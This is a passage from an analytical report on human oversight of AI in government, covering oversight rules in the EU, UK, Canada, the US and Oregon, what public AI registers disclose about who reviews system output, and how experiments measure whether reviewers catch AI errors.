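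The Department for Work and Pensions would probably pass this test for its advances model, because its officials can approve flagged requests and often do. But it could pass without finding out whether those officials refuse the right people.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of the current rules. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

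The words "can be" and "enabled" mean that the system only has to make oversight possible, so a supplier could meet the requirement with a product that no agency ever oversees well. Officials can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. An official might define the term correctly in a training quiz and still accept a wrong recommendation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the agency's own duties. An agency must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But Article 26 leaves agencies free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures, and it sets no minimum time for each case. The supplier, which knows the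 software, doesn't know the caseload. The agency does, but it can still give each official 200 files a day unless someone persuades a regulator that this falls short of "necessary support".

The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). An agency may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the right competence, training and authority. This requirement is easy to check because Article 12 requires the system's log to identify the people who verified each result.

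How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who confirms or challenges the first one's decision and two reviewers who judge at the same time without knowing each other's answers. It considers simultaneous review better at preventing one reviewer's judgement from biasing the other's. Article 14 doesn't specify which arrangement it requires, and in either one both people may have seen the same suggested match. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the public bodies most likely to use the technology, need not follow the rule if two-person verification is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

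None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and, according to the National Law Review, took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many in public benefits, policing and migration. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

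Older systems have even longer to comply. If a benefits agency starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the agency and its supplier have until 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter for oversight because they are the most likely place for a definition of "effectively overseen" that an inspector can test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

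The same amendment weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when more is at stake. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the likely effects are small or moderate, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, "the final decision must be made by a human". The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, revised it in June 2025 and kept this requirement.

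This helps officials concentrate on the decisions that can do the most harm. The directive also requires departments to publish the assessment, train staff, monitor results and, for all but the lowest level, obtain an outside review of the system. These requirements are more demanding than anything in Article 22, but they mostly concern the system and its documentation. A department can satisfy the rule about the final decision by showing that an official made it, even if its officials accept every recommendation.

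In the US, the main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. This is an improvement on rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, because an agency can't avoid the requirements by adding a person to the process.

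Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also test the system before use, assess its impact, train and assess the people who operate it, monitor it afterwards and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to document that they were following these practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them. The memorandum lets each agency decide what oversight is "suitable". An agency could reasonably include its reviewers in the required testing, since the tests should reflect real use, but the memorandum doesn't require it to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

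| Rule | What it requires of the person | What proof it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Presence; regulators' guidance adds power and competence | None specific to the reviewer, though courts may look at how far people follow a score |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, which implies power | No set measure; the extent of profiling is relevant |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Power and competence, with effectiveness as a design aim | Suppliers' technical documentation and system logs |
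| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Presence at the final decision, with training | Published impact assessment and outside review of the system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "Suitable" oversight, with training | Documented testing, impact assessment and monitoring |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring that oversight be effective, but none of these rules requires an agency to provide a detection rate or a false override rate.

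### When closing a ticket counts as review

Broad requirements eventually have to become instructions for staff. Oregon's are short enough to show what can happen on the way.

Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026), adopted in June, requires state agencies to build human oversight into their everyday use of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and of agentic AI. It doesn't cover the older statistical and machine-learning systems that, as the policy acknowledges, agencies have used to make decisions for many years. The policy therefore applies when an agency uses a chatbot to draft a letter about a benefit, but not when it uses a conventional risk score to decide who gets the benefit.

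The accompanying form, the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), requires agencies to specify what needs human review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Reviewers should confirm that the output is correct and suitable for its purpose, and that they are willing to stand behind it. Agencies need to log reviews only "if deemed appropriate", and to check the log only if they deem it necessary. According to the form, agencies can often rely on existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket.

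There is a sensible reason for this. If staff had to fill in a separate record every time they used AI to tidy up an email, they would soon do it carelessly or stop reporting their AI use. A named person who signs something also takes responsibility for it. But staff signed documents and closed tickets before they had AI, so these actions can't show that anyone checks its output. An official who spends ten minutes comparing a summary with its source leaves the same record as one who closes the ticket without reading the summary.

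In the form's worked example, which is for low-risk internal use, reviewers "scan the output" and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and conclusions. Reviewers who do this would catch a wrong date in a summary but would probably miss an omission, even with the clear citations and traceable sources the form recommends.

Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." This may well make reviewers more careful. But it also assigns blame before anyone has checked that the reviewer has the time and information to do the job, which is how people end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

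Oregon plans to be stricter where AI could affect rights or safety. The state's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) lists a testing plan with results and pass/fail thresholds, a monitoring plan, and a public disclosure that describes where humans are involved and how people can appeal. The detailed specifications are still in development. The tests listed so far cover the system's accuracy, fairness, privacy, security and robustness, so an agency could pass all of them without testing whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

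### What the rules take for granted

The EDPS has listed twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight, grouped by whether they concern the technology, how people interact with it, or how people behave. It doesn't interpret the law or match the assumptions to these laws, but many of the connections are fairly clear from the wording of the rules.

Two assumptions are about technology. The first is that a system will operate under the conditions its designers expected. Article 14 partly depends on this, because suppliers must identify the oversight measures before they sell the system, based on its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The second is that a system will hand an unusual case to a person. This matters at Canada's lower levels, where no official need be involved if the system doesn't recognise that a case is unusual. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker,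 used with a British GP service, which sometimes missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

The largest group, with seven assumptions, concerns how people and systems work together. Article 22, read literally, assumes that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. As a counterexample, the EDPS cites a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool's prediction. The EDPS advises agencies to treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The SCHUFA ruling moves EU law some way towards this position.

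Canada's rule about the final decision depends more on the assumption that automation doesn't influence human judgement. An official who is formally free to decide anything may still start from the system's answer. Article 14 mentions this problem, automation bias, but its remedy assumes that people who know about the bias can counteract it.

Article 14 also requires overseers to have authority and a practical way to override the system, and it assumes they will have both in practice. But local managers can restrict authority that overseers formally hold. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers were allowed to change the category. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance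 on when to intervene, and a better override button from the supplier would not have solved any of these problems.

Explanations are another common remedy. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools", and Oregon asks for enough explanation to show how the AI reached its conclusions. The EDPS cautions that explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, which a later section examines through experiments. It still recommends explainable systems, but it objects to assuming that an explanation makes someone a better overseer.

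The last two assumptions in this group are that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. Almost every rule here relies on the first to some degree. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks that persist after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, which comes close to the second assumption. But those requirements include accuracy and robustness, so the Act doesn't permit a supplier to sell a bad system and rely on the overseer to make up for its defects. Relying on oversight in this way is more dangerous where the human is the main safeguard. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in a number of cases, and its suppliers relied on doctors to notice. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it confidently.

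The final three assumptions are that operators know what to do, can do it and have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions". Article 26 and the US memorandum address the first with training. Training is worthwhile, because judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly received too little of it to interpret a tool that scores the risk of domestic violence.

Training does less for the second, because the task itself may be too hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. As for intentions, an office could follow every rule in the table while its managers reward staff for closing cases, even if the staff care about protecting claimants. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets rewarded staff for the number of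 debt notices they issued.

In a separate set of measures for organisations, the EDPS says agencies should give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions, training and protection from reprisals when they override a system. The rules cover training best and are much weaker on time, which is probably the most expensive of these measures. Without enough time, a trained official with full authority may have no chance to use that training or authority.

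### Is a weak requirement better than none?

Green argues that these requirements fail because people can't provide the oversight they call for. Rules on "solely" automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a token reviewer, and in fields such as criminal justice a human usually makes the final decision anyway. A right to reconsideration puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know they can object. Discretion to override an algorithm doesn't reliably help either, since most of the studies Green cites found that people tend to use it in the wrong cases. Requiring "meaningful" review adds conditions that are hard to meet or that research suggests may not improve decisions.

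European and British regulators have warned in guidance that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. An agency could respond by pressing staff to override the system more often, but if the system is usually right, many of the extra overrides would be mistakes.

Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts blame to the people operating it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score may not change a sentence, judges have no reason to see it, and if it does change sentences,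 the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. Even if the score only reassured judges about conclusions they had already reached, as a defender of the ruling might argue, the state would not know whether that reassurance was justified.

Austria's employment service made a similar pair of claims about the algorithm it used to help decide what support jobseekers received. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a human had to review. The agency could therefore take credit for the algorithm's successes and hold the reviewer responsible for its failures.

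The best reply to Green is that a legal duty can be enforced. Once Article 26 applies, a regulator will be able to ask an agency who oversees its system, what training they had and whether they have the authority to intervene. Without the duty, the agency could answer that nobody is responsible. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, wants people to be able to challenge oversight arrangements in court and institutions to publish the results of tests of their overseers' performance. Both are easier to demand from an agency that already has a legal duty to oversee its AI.

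Duties can also become stricter. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators later said that human involvement must be "meaningful" to take a decision outside the article, and the SCHUFA judgment then made it relevant how closely people follow a score in practice. This is progress, and Green's survey came too early to include the judgment. But laws can also become less strict, as the EU's delays and its weaker literacy duty show. The courts and regulators that tightened Article 22 mostly considered whether the human's role was a formality. They haven't yet asked for evidence that the human improves the decision.

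On balance, the reply justifies keeping the duty, but it doesn't support the assumption that oversight works because the law requires it. Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than simply removing the human. An agency would have to justify both the algorithm and the human check before using them.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system or careful the reviewer. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. A reliable one could largely handle a decision that follows fixed rules, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In cases between these two, people should decide by default,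 and the agency could add the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it helped them.

The agency would then have to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with ordinary volunteers, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. If the results were good enough, the agency could adopt the system. It would still have to monitor how officials responded, because laboratory tests don't reproduce a backlog of cases and officials' habits can change after the first few months.

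Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. US federal and state agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as federal agencies already do when they make regulations.

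The proposal would shift responsibility from the caseworker to the leaders who chose the system, and this is its strongest part. It would be slow and expensive, so Green would reserve it for high-stakes uses. Public approval is hardest to arrange for systems like the UK's advances model, because the department withholds details that might help fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority has shown that an outside body can examine such a system in confidence. A similar body could also check the evidence on reviewers, but the public would have to trust its conclusion without seeing all the evidence, which Green's proposal was meant to avoid.

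## What public registers say about oversight

To find out who oversees a particular government AI system, people usually have to start with an AI register, where a government lists and describes its systems. Many governments still don't have a complete one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed 36 countries and found that 35 used AI somewhere in government. Only three had a register that agencies must contribute to, and another ten had a voluntary one (Das and Guha, 2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*).

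### How an entry gets written

In the US, each federal agency fills in a questionnaire about every AI use, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the answers into one public file. Agencies decide for themselves what stage a system has reached and whether it counts as "high-impact", and those two decisions determine which other questions they have to answer. An agency must report on testing, operator training, monitoring and appeals for a system that is in use and high-impact, but it can skip all of these questions if it classes the same system as not high-impact.

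Some agencies check entries before publishing them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), called the Inventory Lead, reviews submissions for completeness and accuracy. This review can catch a missing or outdated answer, but it is unlikely to reveal that caseworkers accept every recommendation, because the Inventory Lead reads what colleagues have written rather than watching caseworkers work.

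The UK also relies on self-declaration. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has been mandatory for central government since February 2024, and a "senior responsible owner" in each organisation answers for the accuracy of its records. But no outside body reviews the records, and organisations face no penalty for leaving a system out (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). Each organisation decides when a change is big enough to require an update.

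In China, companies that offer AI services to the public must file a security assessment and can't launch until the regulator accepts it. Pi and colleagues couldn't establish how thoroughly officials verify these filings, and the public sees only a short summary. China's register therefore involves more outside checking than the UK's but gives the public less information.

Agencies write their own register entries, so the entries are weak evidence of what reviewers do. Entries can also be wrong about whether a system is running. FedScoop once found the US State Department still listing a project to forecast violence and Covid-19 that the department said was no longer active. In 2022 two English police forces published a record for DARAT, a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went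 into use. By 2025 the forces had not updated the record, so it did not show that the tool was on hold.

### Three years of the US inventory

Das and colleagues compared the US federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The inventories grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then to 3,611. The public file went from 10 columns to 62 and then down to 36.

To follow individual systems, the researchers had to work out which entries described the same one. The 2024 file had no identifying numbers, the other two years used different formats, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or almost exactly. They then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, giving most weight to the title. An algorithm proposed the best matches, and one of the researchers accepted or rejected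 the likely ones. For example, the researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

This produced 1,332 linked pairs between 2024 and 2025, including 170 from the manual review. Only 150 systems could be followed through all three years. The findings about change apply to systems that kept a recognisable name or description, because an unmatched entry isn't necessarily a new or abandoned system.

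The researchers compared answers only where OMB required one in both years. Without this restriction, a blank might mean only that the question no longer applied.

In 2024, OMB asked whether a system that could affect people's rights or safety could act without direct human involvement. More than 60 per cent of the responses were "no". OMB dropped this question from the 2025 questionnaire, which it wrote under a new administration and a new memorandum, M-25-21. It also stopped asking whether people could opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead.

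OMB did add useful questions about operator training and fail-safes for high-impact systems. A "no" to the old question showed only that a person was present. But a reader of the 2025 file can no longer look up whether a person is involved before a system's output takes effect, unless the agency mentions it elsewhere.

There is even less information about ordinary office assistants. In 2024 agencies reported each use of common commercial AI products separately. In 2025 OMB moved these products to a separate file, where each agency said whether it used commercial AI for each of 20 common tasks. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The share of agencies using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0 per cent to 86.7 per cent, but the new format probably explains some of this increase, because one "yes" now covers the whole agency.

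For the separate file, OMB did not ask about the data these products use or who checks their output. The public therefore has no statement about oversight to assess for some of the most widely used AI in the federal government.

### Leaving the highest category

In 2024 agencies classed their most consequential systems as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. OMB merged these into a single high-impact category for 2025, defined by much the same effects. Of the 272 linked systems in the old categories, 228 became high-impact. The other 44, about one in six, did not, so their agencies no longer had to report on training, monitoring or appeals. Thirteen systems that had been in neither of the old categories became high-impact.

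Agencies may have had good reasons for reclassifying systems, but outsiders often can't tell. For 16 of the 44 reclassified systems, agencies chose the label "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They classed the other 28 as simply "not high-impact", a bigger change that requires no written reason, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

Written reasons weren't always informative either. Agencies gave 109 justifications for "presumed" systems but used only 69 different texts. The Justice Department gave the same one-sentence reason for all 32 of its entries. It simply negated OMB's definition by saying that the system's output was not a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect.

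Other agencies based their reasons on the people who use the output. DHS wrote that staff could use the results of one matching tool only for "investigative leads" and never as the determining factor in enforcement action. It didn't explain how analysts weigh a match against other evidence.

This type of reason partly undoes M-25-21's rule that adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the safeguards. An agency can instead argue that the output isn't the principal basis for its reviewers' decisions because they consider so much else. That may well be true, but it depends on how much reviewers rely on the output in practice, which the entry leaves out.

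Agencies also classify similar systems differently. The Office of Justice Programs and the Bureau of Prisons, both part of the Justice Department, each reported PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Only the Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact.

### What agencies wrote about their riskiest systems

Agencies had to describe the potential impacts of high-impact systems already in use, but they left that answer blank for 102 systems, or 44.9 per cent. They reported having established operator training for only 18.1 per cent of the systems.

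Much of the gap in these figures comes from one department, Veterans Affairs (VA), which accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about impacts and left the training question blank for every system. The Justice Department said that training was in progress for all of its systems. Without VA, the share of systems with established training is at least 30 per cent. This is still low, but operators may have been trained even where the answer was blank. Agencies also didn't say what operators learned about interpreting or overriding the AI, so "established" training doesn't show that they are well prepared.

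Das and colleagues sorted the answers about potential impacts into four kinds:

- *Deferring* means putting the question off. DHS wrote of a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which was already in use, that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".
- *Proceduralizing* means naming a governance process instead of explaining it. In many entries, the Justice Department wrote that the person responsible had "relied on DOJ AI governance practices" to evaluate the risks.
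- *Routing* means identifying an error and assigning it to people. In one example, problem cases go to a "manual resolution queue" that "authorized and trained personnel" work through.
- *Naming* means identifying possible errors without saying who would catch them. DHS warned that its Passenger Security Assessment Model could produce false positives and false negatives, and that bias could affect certain types of travellers more than others. It didn't say who reviews a flagged traveller or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

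Only routing describes human oversight, and even then the reader has to trust that the right cases reach the queue.

Naming the ways a system can fail is probably more useful than it looks, because it tells auditors what to test. If an agency admits that its system can miss dangerous travellers, auditors can test for that, but they have nothing to look for if it only cites its governance practices.

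### Two rewritten entries

Agencies also changed how they described the same system from one year to the next. In 2024, VA compared its radiology tool Nediser to "a Radiology resident who provides draft reports that the Attending Radiologist reviews". In 2025, it replaced the comparison with a statement that the tool "always requires human in the loop", but reported no change to the tool itself.

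The new wording sounds more reassuring but contains less information. From the 2024 version, a reader could learn that a senior radiologist was checking a draft report. "Human in the loop" could mean a radiologist who looks at every scan again, or someone who presses a button to release the report. The older comparison had a weakness too, because senior doctors know from experience what kinds of mistakes residents make, and software may make different ones.

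DHS made more changes to its entry for Hurricane Score, its case-review tool. In 2024 the department named two sources of error, false positives and bias, and said it dealt with both through testing and monitoring. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives. It also described the score as "one of many factors" in case management and no longer listed country of origin among the demographic features the model used. In 2024 it had reported an established process for contesting an outcome, but in 2025 it said the law ruled out an appeal.

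DHS didn't explain any of these revisions. The department might have removed country of origin from the model, or only from the description. The change about appeals is the most serious for oversight. If the people affected can't contest the result, they depend more on staff to notice when the score is wrong, and the phrase "one of many factors" gives no detail on how staff would do that.

Many differences between the 2024 and 2025 answers probably reflect changes in how departments filled in the form rather than changes in dozens of separate systems. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer for the same systems in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89 per cent of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and VA accounted for 84 per cent of those that disappeared. In 2024, for example, VA described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs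 Score, including race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but it left those questions blank in 2025.

### What changed later in 2026

The published figures also went out of date quickly. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that journalists asked 28 agencies about their progress. Six agencies, including VA, NASA and the Labor and State Departments, had met the requirements. Some had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. DHS and the Justice Department were among those behind, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

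VA later completed its answers for most of its high-impact systems and moved the rest to categories that didn't require answers. The 94 blanks were therefore partly due to timing. In July, DHS published an update that generally filled in its missing answers. It also retired some systems and withdrew its claim that others were already deployed, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports. Hurricane Score was one of the four retired systems.

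These updates are an improvement, but they don't necessarily mean oversight got better. An empty field can disappear because an agency trained its reviewers, or because it moved the system to a category where nobody asks about training. An answer can disappear because OMB dropped the question, the agency reclassified the system, the agency left the field blank, or the system itself changed. Only the last of these is a change in how the government uses AI, but all four look the same in OMB's combined file.

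### Canada, the UK and Germany

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Government employees are the intended users of about 86 per cent of the systems, so oversight mostly depends on officials. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry and found a lot about what the systems can do and how much time they should save, but little about how officials review the output or what training they receive.

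One of the most consequential entries is Fuzzy Search, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but the agency says almost nothing about how officers interpret its flags. A flag might be a suggestion that an officer can ignore or a trigger for a mandatory search, and those are very different kinds of oversight.

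Some systems may be missing from the register. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and researchers and others have raised concerns about it for years. No system of that name appears in the register. It may be listed under a different name, but then people who know it as Chinook won't find it.

The UK's records are longer, with a plain summary and a more detailed section about how each tool works. Organisations use the same template for a simple rule-based classifier as for a chatbot. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Some organisations also register tools that the requirement doesn't cover, such as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's internal chatbot, which answers staff questions about human resources.

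Germany has no comprehensive federal register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) audited the two closest things to one. The first, MaKI, is a "marketplace" of AI in public administration that listed 115 active systems in May 2026. The second, *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, covers 1,305 projects but mostly promotes research and industry. Participation in both appears to be voluntary.

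MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the auditors analysed. The register gives some systems a risk category but doesn't describe any concrete oversight measures or what officials should do if something goes wrong. Neither platform publishes rules on how often agencies must update their entries. The auditors found no systems from the federal police, despite credible reports that German police forces use AI.

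### Matching statements to designs

Each of the seven oversight designs involves a particular person acting at a particular time, so one test of a register statement is whether a reader can tell which design it describes. The table applies this test to two UK records and four US statements, which are illustrations, not a representative sample.

| System | What the agency wrote | Closest design | What the statement leaves open |
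|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit advances model, UK | "there is always a human intervention and decision" | Review of referred cases | What the official sees and how long they have |
| DARAT, UK | The tool would help police officers grade risk | Approval of every case, if officers set the final grade | Whether officers can depart from the tool's result |
| Nediser, US, 2024 | A senior radiologist reviews the draft report | Checking an assistant's draft | Whether the radiologist also rereads the scan |
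| Nediser, US, 2025 | "always requires human in the loop" | Approval of every case, or checking a draft | Who the human is and what they check |
| DHS matching tool, US | Results are only "investigative leads" | Approval of every case, if an analyst must confirm each match | How analysts weigh a match |
| Passenger Security Assessment Model, US | The model may produce false positives and negatives | None | Who reviews a flagged traveller |

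Readers need outside knowledge to classify some of these statements. The one about Universal Credit advances, for example, could easily describe approval of every case. To see that officials review referred cases, the reader also has to know that a high risk score is what sends a request to them.

Five of the six statements mention or imply a person who acts on an individual output. None mentions later review or limits set in advance. Six statements are far too few to show what agencies usually do.

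### What registers in 72 countries ask

These gaps are common elsewhere. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, drawn from national registers and international collections. They sorted the questions into 23 common fields. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible. But only the US register had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and US registers had one for risks, and only the French and US registers had one for evaluation by outsiders.

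Human involvement is one of the 23 fields, but it combines questions that mean different things. Das and Guha grouped "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" under this heading, which is reasonable when comparing so many registers. But for a person whose claim an AI has flagged, it matters a lot whether an official must approve the refusal or may intervene if asked. Counting the registers that mention human involvement therefore wouldn't show how many describe a check that could help that person.

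A register that asks for more information doesn't necessarily get it. The US register covered 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but agencies had filled in only 54.9 per cent of the available fields on average. Argentina's register was complete but covered only five fields. A government could therefore look transparent by asking its agencies for very little information.

Registers may also miss systems that other lists contain. The UK's own register had 133 records, and a European collection had 135 records for the UK, but Das and Guha could confirm only six matches between the two. Some systems probably appear in both under different names, and the lists have different purposes, so the small overlap doesn't prove that the UK left systems out. But a missing entry in a national register isn't enough to conclude that the government doesn't use a system.

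### The case for registers

Registers are new, and some are improving. DHS listed 67 AI uses in its 2023 inventory and 158 active ones in the next. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* says the later version adds to the department's privacy documents and clears up earlier inconsistencies. Across the US government, agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025 than in 2024. The share of blank answers to OMB's question about who developed each system, for example, fell from about one in five to under 3 per cent.

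The greatest benefit of public registers may be that they let people find out that a system exists. In January 2026 DHS reported more than 200 AI uses, and the list showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had added 25 since the previous July (FedScoop, 2026). The Small Business Administration's 2025 inventory was its first published list of AI uses and came two months late, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. A journalist or lawyer who knows that a system exists can ask who reviews its output.

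Pi and colleagues add that even entries with little detail can be useful in large numbers. Together, they may show which agencies are adopting AI fastest and for what. This could help an auditor choose where to look.

Blank answers can be informative too, if the reader knows why they are blank. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS asked good questions about impact in its 2024 inventory but often left out the answers. It also found that in 63 per cent of entries DHS didn't say whether the system used personal information. Most of those entries were for new or retired projects, and OMB didn't require an answer at every stage. A blank is much more worrying if the agency had to answer and the system is making decisions about people.

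Filling in an entry may also improve oversight inside the agency. Peljto and colleagues describe Dutch research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use. Only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

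These are good reasons to keep registers and fund the staff who maintain them, but a register entry is not evidence that oversight works. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports a complaint from Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a US think tank, that it was extremely difficult to tell from the Justice Department's inventory how good the AI was or "who's conducting the oversight". If a reader can't identify the overseer, the entry is evidence only of nominal oversight.

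### What an entry should record

Das and colleagues want OMB to give each system a permanent identifying number, keep its history, and log changes to the questions. Agencies would have to give reasons whenever they moved a system into or out of the highest category. The public file would also show which missing answers are overdue and which are no longer required or may legally be withheld. A reader could then tell whether the 2025 changes to Hurricane Score reflected a different system or only a different description.

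Their recommendation about human oversight is to replace general assurances with the conditions that reviewers work under:

- **Timing.** The agency would state when the review takes place, so that readers could tell whether the reviewer can stop a decision or only correct future ones.
- **Evidence.** It would list what the reviewer sees, such as the original file, a summary or only a score.
- **Power to reject.** It would say whether the reviewer can refuse the output.
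- **Training.** It would report what preparation reviewers receive. To be useful, this would need to cover how to recognise the system's typical errors, and not only how to operate it.
- **Time.** It would report how long reviewers have.
- **Appeal.** It would explain how the people affected can contest the outcome.

An entry for Nediser could do this in a few sentences. Suppose VA wrote that a senior radiologist reads every draft beside the original scan before signing it, can rewrite or discard the draft, has completed a course on the tool's known errors, and has ten minutes for each report, and that patients can ask for a second reading. These details are invented, but they are no harder to write than "always requires human in the loop", and an inspector could check each one against rotas, training records and system logs.

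A standard that nine European cities developed together already covers some of these questions, with required fields for how people can intervene and how the public can object. Joining is voluntary, however, and because cities answer in free text, a city could still write that a human is always involved. OMB could prevent this by asking about each condition separately. Canada could do the same when it replaces its first register, which it plans to do by the end of 2026.

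## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers test how many of an AI's errors reviewers catch by giving people cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases. They can then calculate the detection rate and the false override rate.

A good experiment also includes people who judge the same cases without AI. Without this comparison, researchers might find that reviewers corrected half of the AI's mistakes but not learn that they would have avoided nearly all of them by working alone. Some researchers instead ask each person to answer twice, before and after seeing the advice. Others keep the advice the same and change only what people believe about it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled the score as coming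 from either a person or an AI, and used the experts' revised marks to measure how much of the error remained.

### Recognising errors and being willing to object

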